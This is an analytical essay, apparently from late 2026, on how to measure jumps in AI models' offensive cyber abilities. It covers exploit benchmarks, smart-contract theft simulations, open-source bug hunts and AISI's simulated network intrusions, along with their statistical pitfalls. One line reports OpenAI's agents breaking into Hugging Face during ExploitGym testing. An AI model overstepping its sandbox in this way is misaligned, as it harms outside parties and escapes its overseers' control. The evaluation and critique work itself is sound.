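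If an attack counts only when the judge model traces it to the intended flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, a factor of about ten. If any route to the secret string counts, the totals are 226 and 36, a factor of about six. The choice affects the comparison with GPT-5.5 even more, because GPT-5.5 exploited the intended flaw 120 times but retrieved 210 strings. Mythos Preview leads it by 31% on the first count and 8% on the second.

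The stricter count is better for comparing skill at building exploits because every model faces the same problem, although an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The wider count also includes some skill at finding flaws. Wang and colleagues saw models switch to an easier flaw they came across near the intended one and, more rarely, decide that the intended flaw was useless and search the program for another.

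In a check of the models as judges against human experts, Claude's only mistakes in 58 cases were accepting two of the 28 exploits that should have failed, both of which exploited the wrong flaw. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. Only Claude judged the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At its rate of wrong acceptances, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which would hardly affect a tenfold difference.

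Giving up early is a bigger problem for comparing generations. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited only seven of the intended flaws. It often decided that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped, after an average of 14 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 worked for an average of 67 minutes. Its lower score is therefore poor evidence that it is worse at exploitation.

The gap between the strongest models widened when they had more time or faced more defences. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 found almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, so the standard time limit understates the difference between them. Wang and colleagues also switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes, GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120 and Opus 4.6 kept none of its 15. Mythos Preview had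 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 before the change and 2.1 times as many after it.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks have a solution. Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every flaw, and some flaws may allow only a crash. Their experiments together solved 239 tasks, so at least that many, about 27%, are solvable. In September OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, and the company now runs the benchmark in its own isolated version. If that version has the same tasks, at least 42% are solvable.

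It is hard to say how much better Astra is than Sol without knowing how many of the tasks are solvable. If all of them are, Astra's odds of success are 1.7 times Sol's. If only 60% are, the ratio is 2.4, and at 45% it would be 7.9. The 12-point rise could therefore be an ordinary improvement, or it could mean that Astra has solved nearly all the solvable tasks.

### Counting stolen money

Anthropic's SCONE-bench scores exploits in dollars. Its targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that takes the money in a local simulation. For their May 2026 update, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real exploits became known after 1 January 2026. That was the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison, so none could have read about those thefts in training.

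With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model, and was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Anthropic had earlier estimated that the simulated takings of its successive models doubled every 1.1 months up to Opus 4.5. For later models, the doubling time fell to 0.7 months. At that pace, a 75% lead equals about two and a half weeks of progress (log₂ 1.75 ≈ 0.81 doublings). SCONE-bench shows extremely fast improvement but no large break from the trend at Mythos Preview, although the 0.7-month estimate includes that model.

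Both doubling times are uncertain. The first comes from an older set of contracts, so the change of targets may explain some of the apparent acceleration. The total taken also depends heavily on the richest contracts, and one extra success can add millions of dollars. The trend cannot last on this set, because doubling every 0.7 months would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion within a year, far more than the 12 contracts hold. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so later models can gain little except by draining the same contracts more thoroughly.

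### From 18 flaws to a perfect score

ExploitBench was useful for testing the strongest models for less than four months. Lee and Brumley published it in mid-May. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described that model as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on the benchmark while using about a third of the output tokens. Government testers were using it by July, when NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used it to compare a Chinese model with others. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

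Astra's score is easy to interpret, since a model can only get 100% by reaching arbitrary code execution on all 41 flaws. Sol's is harder to interpret because the launch page does not define the percentage. If it is the share of all 16 capabilities, a model could score 78.5% with many fewer complete exploits. OpenAI also ran its own implementation of the benchmark, so neither score is directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. The gap between models can also depend on the turn limit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, narrowed when both had 600 turns instead of 300.

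OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym, because more defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, probably because of how the flaws were chosen. ExploitBench's 41 flaws came from a tracker of V8 exploits, and Astra has now shown that all of them are exploitable. Many of ExploitGym's came from automated bug-finding and may not be exploitable. A score therefore depends on how the testers picked the flaws as well as on the model.

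### Did the models remember the answers?

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are some descriptions of how to exploit them. Randomised checks prevent a model from passing with a memorised address, but it could still reuse a memorised attack plan and work out the new details. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques from their training, much as a human researcher would, but do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run.

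One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain by memorization, because there was no public account of its technique. The published exploits for the same flaw depended on luck, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

Contamination can also look like a jump in ability. A newer model's training data is usually more recent, so it may include descriptions of flaws that were not in its predecessor's data. The newer model's score would then rise even if it were no better at attacking unfamiliar software.

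OpenAI cited contamination concerns when it built a new version of ExploitBench, which it calls an internal port, from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The results were much lower:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| Port to recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Port, with Sol hitting fewer limits | 11.5% | – |

OpenAI says Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of the 300-turn limit and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI also reports that Astra used "far fewer output tokens" than Sol.

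The 61-point drop from Astra's perfect score to its 39.0% on the port doesn't measure how much of the perfect score came from memory, because the tests may also differ in difficulty and scoring. The port uses different flaws in newer releases of Chrome, which may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some of them may not permit arbitrary code execution. With 20 flaws, the share exploited at least once would have to be a multiple of 5%, so 5.5% and 39.0% must be averages over repeated attempts. All three scores would fit ten attempts per flaw. ExploitBench normally counts a flaw as exploited if any of several runs succeeds. If OpenAI did the same for the 100%, part of the drop comes from the change in scoring.

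Astra's 39% is also uncertain because of chance. If Astra always exploits some flaws and never exploits the rest, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. That is too small to explain a fall from 100%, but large enough to make the exact size of the fall unreliable. To isolate the effect of memory, testers would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty, or a capable model that had never seen the old ones, and both are hard to find.

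The port is better evidence of what Astra can do without remembering the answer. Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts, on flaws that were new to it if nothing about them had entered its training. It also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have learned from a published account.

Results on the port are also evidence of a real improvement over Sol. Astra's success rate was 3.4 times Sol's 11.5%, or 7.1 times using the 5.5% figure, so the turn limit accounts for about half of the larger ratio. Astra's lead over the higher Sol score is 27.5 points, with a margin of error of about 26 points on the same all-or-nothing assumption. That margin would be smaller if the two models tended to succeed on the same flaws. OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a new reverse-engineering benchmark, also favor Astra, which solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with Sol's 55.9%.

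The port will soon have the same problem as ExploitBench. Its 20 flaws are now public, and training data from after August 2026 may describe them. To keep the comparison between generations fair, OpenAI would have to collect new flaws for each generation and test the previous model on them too.

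## What do bug hunts in real software add?

A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered when its training ended. In a bug hunt, testers therefore give the model current software, a budget and an objective, such as finding a vulnerability or running code on a device. They plant no flaw and do not know whether the objective can be achieved. When Carlini and colleagues instead asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

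In the researchers' own hunts for zero-days, Claude first rated each file of a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of Mythos Preview then searched one file each, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that produced the most serious finding cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

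The drawback is that nobody has a list of the flaws the model missed. Thirty findings could be nearly everything in the program or a small fraction of it. The count also depends on more than the model. If one run finds flaw i with probability pᵢ, then n independent runs find on average

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

flaws. A better model raises the probabilities and a bigger budget raises n, while earlier searches have already removed the flaws that were easiest to find.

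Suppose a program has 60 easy flaws, which an old and a new model each find in 10% of runs. It also has 40 hard flaws, which the old model finds in 0.1% of runs and the new one in 1%. The expected number of flaws found is then:

| Search | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, program never searched before | 53 | 60 |
| 200 runs, program never searched before | 67 | 95 |
| 20 runs, easy flaws already fixed | 0.8 | 7.3 |

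The new model is ten times better at finding hard flaws, but with 20 runs on a fresh program it finds only 12% more flaws than the old model. Given ten times as many runs, the old model finds more. Once the easy flaws are gone, the new model finds nine times as many as the old one, but its seven findings may look disappointing to anyone who does not also run the old model.

### Firefox exploits and open-source crashes

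In the best-known comparison of the two models, Mythos Preview produced 181 Firefox exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. This measures exploitation more than discovery, because the models start from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview made five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. It succeeded in 72% of these 250 attempts and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6's two successes come from an earlier, less formal experiment with several hundred attempts, so its success rate was about 1% at most. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences.

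Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, which it picked out whichever crash it started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It exploited four distinct bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Mythos Preview therefore had about ninety times as many successful attempts as Opus 4.6 but exploited four times as many bugs. The larger ratio mostly reflects how reliably Mythos Preview recognised and used the most exploitable bugs.

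Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. Anthropic guesses from a few transcripts that Sonnet had recognised those two as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected the others.

Anthropic's graded crash test comes closer to measuring discovery. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed.

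If we count only the worst crash from each run, Mythos Preview crashed a little more than twice as many targets as its predecessor. That is a clear improvement at finding flaws, but less dramatic than the rise in complete takeovers from zero to ten.

A later version of the test suggests a smaller step from Mythos Preview to the next model, Mythos 5. Epoch AI quotes crash rates of 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5. The odds of a crash are about 2.1 times as high for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.8, and about 1.2 times as high for Mythos 5 as for Mythos Preview. These rates are not comparable with April's. Mythos Preview crashed only about 9% of the targets then, so Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or both.

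### Did discovery jump in April 2026?

In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities on public record for 21 organisations that used the model. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in total. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

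Firefox offers the best comparison with an earlier model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that a scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, while Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many even though the earlier fixes had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which should have made the search harder.

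None of these results controls for effort. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, and many organisations searched old code with AI much more intensively than before. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same money. In the invented example above, the old model found about nine times as many hard flaws with ten times as many runs. The published Firefox results do not include the cost of either search.

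The April figure is also hard to attribute to Mythos Preview because flaws take a while to reach the public record, so some of those recorded in April probably came from work that began before partners had the model. The partners' praise needs some caution too, because Anthropic was paying for their access. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview.

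I still expect some of the rise to come from better discovery, because the crash test shows an improvement with equal numbers of runs, but we can't tell how much from the public counts.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, challenged the idea of a jump more directly. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave small, cheap models the relevant code. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully reconstructed a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

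Fort gave the models the vulnerable function in isolation and explained where its input came from. In a real hunt, finding that function among millions of lines of code is much of the work. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not measure autonomous discovery, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search before the model analyzes the code.

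In a follow-up test, false alarms were a bigger problem. Fort ran six models on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. If one function in a thousand contained a flaw, a model that caught every flaw but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Ordinary code is probably less confusing than a freshly repaired function, so the real ratio may be better, but flagging a known flaw is little evidence of skill if the model flags most other code too.

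Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, gave models less help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Semgrep ran several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, through Claude Code and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. None found either one. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that no model reliably identified the main flaw even when the search was narrowed to the right function. Semgrep attributes AISLE's success to prompts that described how the flaw worked.

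AISLE replied with a scanner that does not need anyone to choose the code. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that the scanner has a cheap model write a short security briefing on each file, uses a second request to look for flaws, and filters the results through several rounds of sceptical review. Six models using this scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw found it in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. The review rounds therefore removed most false alarms about this flaw, though Fort and his colleagues already knew what it looked like when they built the scanner.

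Fort's team then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review. The team examined the best 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some as real bugs. Together, this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost under $100.

So cheap models can discover new flaws if someone builds a good system around them. This weakens any claim that discovery became possible only with Mythos Preview. It doesn't show whether the cheap system would match Mythos Preview at equal cost, because AISLE spent under $100 for a few confirmed bugs, while Anthropic spent up to $20,000 on OpenBSD alone for several dozen findings. Nobody has graded both sets of findings by the same standard. AISLE's experiments also cover only the search for flaws, and Fort accepts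 that Mythos Preview outperforms other models in the more inventive parts of building an exploit.

### The curl scans

The most quoted evidence against a jump comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and code library installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes a report he received in May. Someone else had used Mythos Preview to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

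Others had already searched curl thoroughly. In the preceding eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. As Stenberg himself points out, we should therefore expect any model that comes next to find few flaws. Without a scan of the same version of curl by an older model, nobody can tell whether finding one low-severity flaw was a good result.

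But curl still had many vulnerabilities. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the June release fixed 18. AISLE (2026) counts six of these as its own discoveries and credits one to researchers using Anthropic's models and one to researchers using OpenAI's. Most of the flaws were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. Before the June release, Epoch AI had inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That now looks doubtful, because a longer or differently organised search with the same model might have found more.

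The same thing happened in August. Stenberg wrote on the 24th that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), AISLE then submitted 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. AISLE has an interest in this story, but Stenberg posted before AISLE had its result, and curl's own team judged the reports. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, which is rare for curl.

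An empty list therefore shows only that one search stopped producing findings. AISLE's lead also cannot be used to rank the underlying models, because its system can use several of them and the published accounts do not compare what each search cost.

Stenberg's experience also supports the view that earlier models were already good at finding bugs. He says high-quality AI-assisted reports began arriving in about March 2026, before Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview. By late spring, curl was receiving reports at twice the 2025 rate. Researchers without access to the restricted model must have produced much of that increase, and other projects probably experienced something similar.

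### How many findings are real?

Counts of findings include false positives, and the false-positive rate depends on what counts as false. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team reviewed 45 reports from another AI scan. It accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The false-positive rate was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 9% if any genuine bug does.

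Mythos Preview did much better in Anthropic's figures for open-source software than it did on curl. By late May the model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% valid. Only two of the five curl reports were valid, even counting the one that described an ordinary bug. If each report independently had a 90.6% chance of being valid, the chance of two or fewer valid reports out of five would be below 1%. Stricter judging at curl may explain the gap. Curl's code may also have had fewer real flaws left to find, which would make false alarms a larger share of the reports.

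The firms confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 findings as both valid and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied that share to the rest and estimated nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that by September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity used these counts to question Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate, by then 91.4%. Withdrawals were 55% of the reports that had been fixed or withdrawn, but only 9% of the whole ledger. More than 2,000 reports were still open, and rejecting a bad report usually takes less time than fixing a real bug. The final true-positive rate could still be close to Anthropic's figure or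 far below it.

Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% at high or critical and the maintainers put 51.3% there. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' ratings may be lower because they know better which code an attacker can reach. There is also a selection effect, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings first, and a list chosen for high ratings will contain many that the model rated too highly.

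These disagreements matter for measuring a jump because Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding bugs may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That would save a lot of human work, but demonstrating this advantage would require putting the older model's reports through the same checks. The advantage may be small for memory errors, because an automatic tool can confirm a crash whichever model found it. Carlini and colleagues had sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all genuine.

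### GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tests

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, a collection of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86. Each challenge has an objective that testers can verify, but none has a planted flaw or a prepared route to success. FrontierCyber is therefore close to a bug hunt, although a model can solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

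Irregular also tested both models on CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of multi-stage attacks, and on the Atomic Challenges, a set of shorter, narrowly scoped tasks. The last column of the table shows the ratio of Astra's odds of success to Sol's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% | 3.5 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
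| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | – |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | – |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

The Atomic results alone make the two models look similar. On network attacks, Sol was already so close to the maximum score that Astra could gain only six points. On evasion, both models had plenty of room to improve, but Astra apparently did not, so saturation doesn't explain that result. Astra's larger gains elsewhere do not extend to every skill.

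The 23-point gap on FrontierCyber is too large to be chance, since the 95% margin of error with 226 challenges is about 8 points. The difficulty labels are less trustworthy. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, yet Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The tenfold rise in odds on Easy challenges may therefore reflect which tasks were labeled Easy as much as the kind of progress Astra made.

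CyScenarioBench appears to have only ten scenarios, so its average depends heavily on a few of them. Astra solved nine at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Astra's 59% is well above the 36.7% that Epoch AI lists for Claude Mythos 5, which came out three months earlier.

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not identified, including flaws in a widely used database system and in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main defences, so the JavaScript flaw alone would not be enough to compromise an ordinary browser. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular says Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

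At the same assumed price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, but this comparison leaves out the money spent on failed runs. A fairer measure is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of challenges solved.

### What a controlled hunt needs

A fair comparison has to give the old and new models the same version of the code, without fixes for bugs that either model found. It should include both programs that earlier tools have scanned heavily and programs they have hardly touched, because the difference between the models can look small on one kind and large on the other.

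A fair comparison also gives both models the same budget. Anthropic's crash test gave each model one run per entry point, but a run by a stronger model may cost more. When Mythos Preview appeared, Fort guessed that it cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If a run also cost five times as much, the same budget would have paid for five Opus runs per entry point. Opus 4.6 found crashes at about 260 entry points in one pass. Five passes would still find only 260 if each pass crashed the same ones, or about 1,200 if every entry point had the same independent chance of crashing in each pass. Mythos Preview's total of about 600 lies between the two, so we do not know which model finds more crashes per dollar.

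The people who check the findings should not know which model produced them. Stenberg knew he was reading a report from a famous model, and Anthropic was paying for much of the checking in Glasswing. The organisers could put all reports into one format, remove duplicates and shuffle them before the experts or maintainers see them. The results should include the number of distinct confirmed flaws at each severity and the hours of checking needed per confirmed flaw.

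Such a hunt can also give a rough idea of what both models missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both. Applied to flaws, the estimated total is

(flaws found by the old model × flaws found by the new model) / flaws found by both.

If the old model finds 40 flaws, the new one finds 60 and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The method assumes that a flaw found by one model is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice both models tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. In the invented program with 60 easy and 40 hard flaws, 20 runs of each model would give an estimate of about 69 flaws instead of 100.

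## What do simulated network attacks show?

A bug hunt ends once the model has found a flaw or built a working exploit, which is often only the first step in attacking a company. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, let testers measure the rest of the attack, from the first compromised machine to the valuable data.

Simulated network attacks require the model to plan, which capture-the-flag puzzles hardly do. A network of twenty machines offers many starting points, most of which lead nowhere. The model must choose where to begin, decide when to give up on a machine, and keep track of what it has found, since a password from the second machine may only become useful on the ninth. Its mistakes also persist, because nobody restarts the network if the model crashes a service it needs.

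Models that do well on single tasks often fail in simulated network attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's benchmark of multi-stage attacks, describes models that can write code or analyse a network but fail when they must put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix their own errors. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark with several ranges, found similar weaknesses in June. The leading models of the time exploited real flaws in web applications and got some way into networks like a company's. But they missed the less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and did much better in some runs than in others.

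Each run also needs a fresh copy of the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the same target. If that happened in a comparison between generations, the second model tested would look more capable than it was.

### The Last Ones

AISI's first step towards measuring whole attacks was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network but no credentials, and must reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. The table shows the results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Results were still improving with more tokens at that limit.

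| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 13 May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |

The date of the first GPT-5.5 result comes from Willison (2026), who noted at the time that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. The dates of the later results come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

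Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which matters for anyone with a small, badly defended network. But ten runs are very few for measuring the gap between models. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint had been equally likely to finish, Mythos would still have had all three completions about one time in ten. The difference between three completions and six is weaker evidence, because two models that each finish 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The table is therefore not enough to show that the later checkpoint was better than the first one or GPT-5.5.

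### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later Mythos checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, including the first Mythos checkpoint.

If the first checkpoint had also made ten attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, it would have failed all of them only about 3% of the time. Together with the higher count on The Last Ones, this makes a real improvement likely. AISI concluded that a notable jump can happen without a new release, since a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what the best models can do.

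In the early failures on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model could not attack such equipment. In a long chain, a failure at one step leaves the model's ability at every later step untested.

### Counting steps and counting completions

The improvement at the first Mythos checkpoint looks different on AISI's two measures. The share of the attack's steps completed rose from half to about two-thirds, while the full attack went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

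Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven runs, or about 18 each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's failed runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average run, and most of the rise in the average came from the three complete runs. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it sets the model's seven worst runs against all ten of Opus 4.6's. Even so, the average of 22 does not describe a typical run. One possible explanation is that a few steps in the middle were much harder than the others, and that a model that got past them could often finish.

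Counting steps has the same advantages as partial credit in ExploitBench. Failed runs still provide information, and the count can give early warning, since Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it.

But the steps, like ExploitBench's tiers, are not equally hard. The count also depends on the route the designers laid out. A model that finds a shortcut to the database has done better than one that follows the route, but it completes fewer of the listed steps.

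The completion rate is probably the more important number for a release decision because it is closer to what an attacker wants. An intruder who stops at step 22 may have stolen some passwords but does not have the database. The step count is more useful for anticipating a change. Testers should report both, ideally with the result of every run, because an average of 22 steps could come from ten similar runs or from a mixture of complete successes and early failures.

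### Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

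*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a workstation reserved for their most sensitive tasks, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software meant to block attacks. The model starts on a machine with network access but has no account on the company's systems. AISI gives it only an objective, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part.

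AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy's designers planted none, so they did not know beforehand whether a model could get through.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
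|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would barely change the results.

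The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin also quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI was also struck by how the models got through the hardened services. They formed hypotheses about the services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, partly because those ranges had planted paths, and a model that can follow one has little reason to do original research. Sol's failures on the same network are better evidence that the Astra models had gained some ability, although they do not show which ability Sol lacked.

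### How large was the jump?

A pass-or-fail test shows the clearest possible difference between generations when one fails every attempt and the next passes every attempt. That difference is too large to be luck, but it gives only a lower limit on the improvement, and that limit is rather low.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence. If Sol also made twelve attempts and failed them all, its true rate could be anything up to about 22%. A rise from 22% to 78% multiplies the odds of success by about 12, while a rise from 0.1% to 99.9% multiplies them by about a million. Either rise could produce a table like AISI's.

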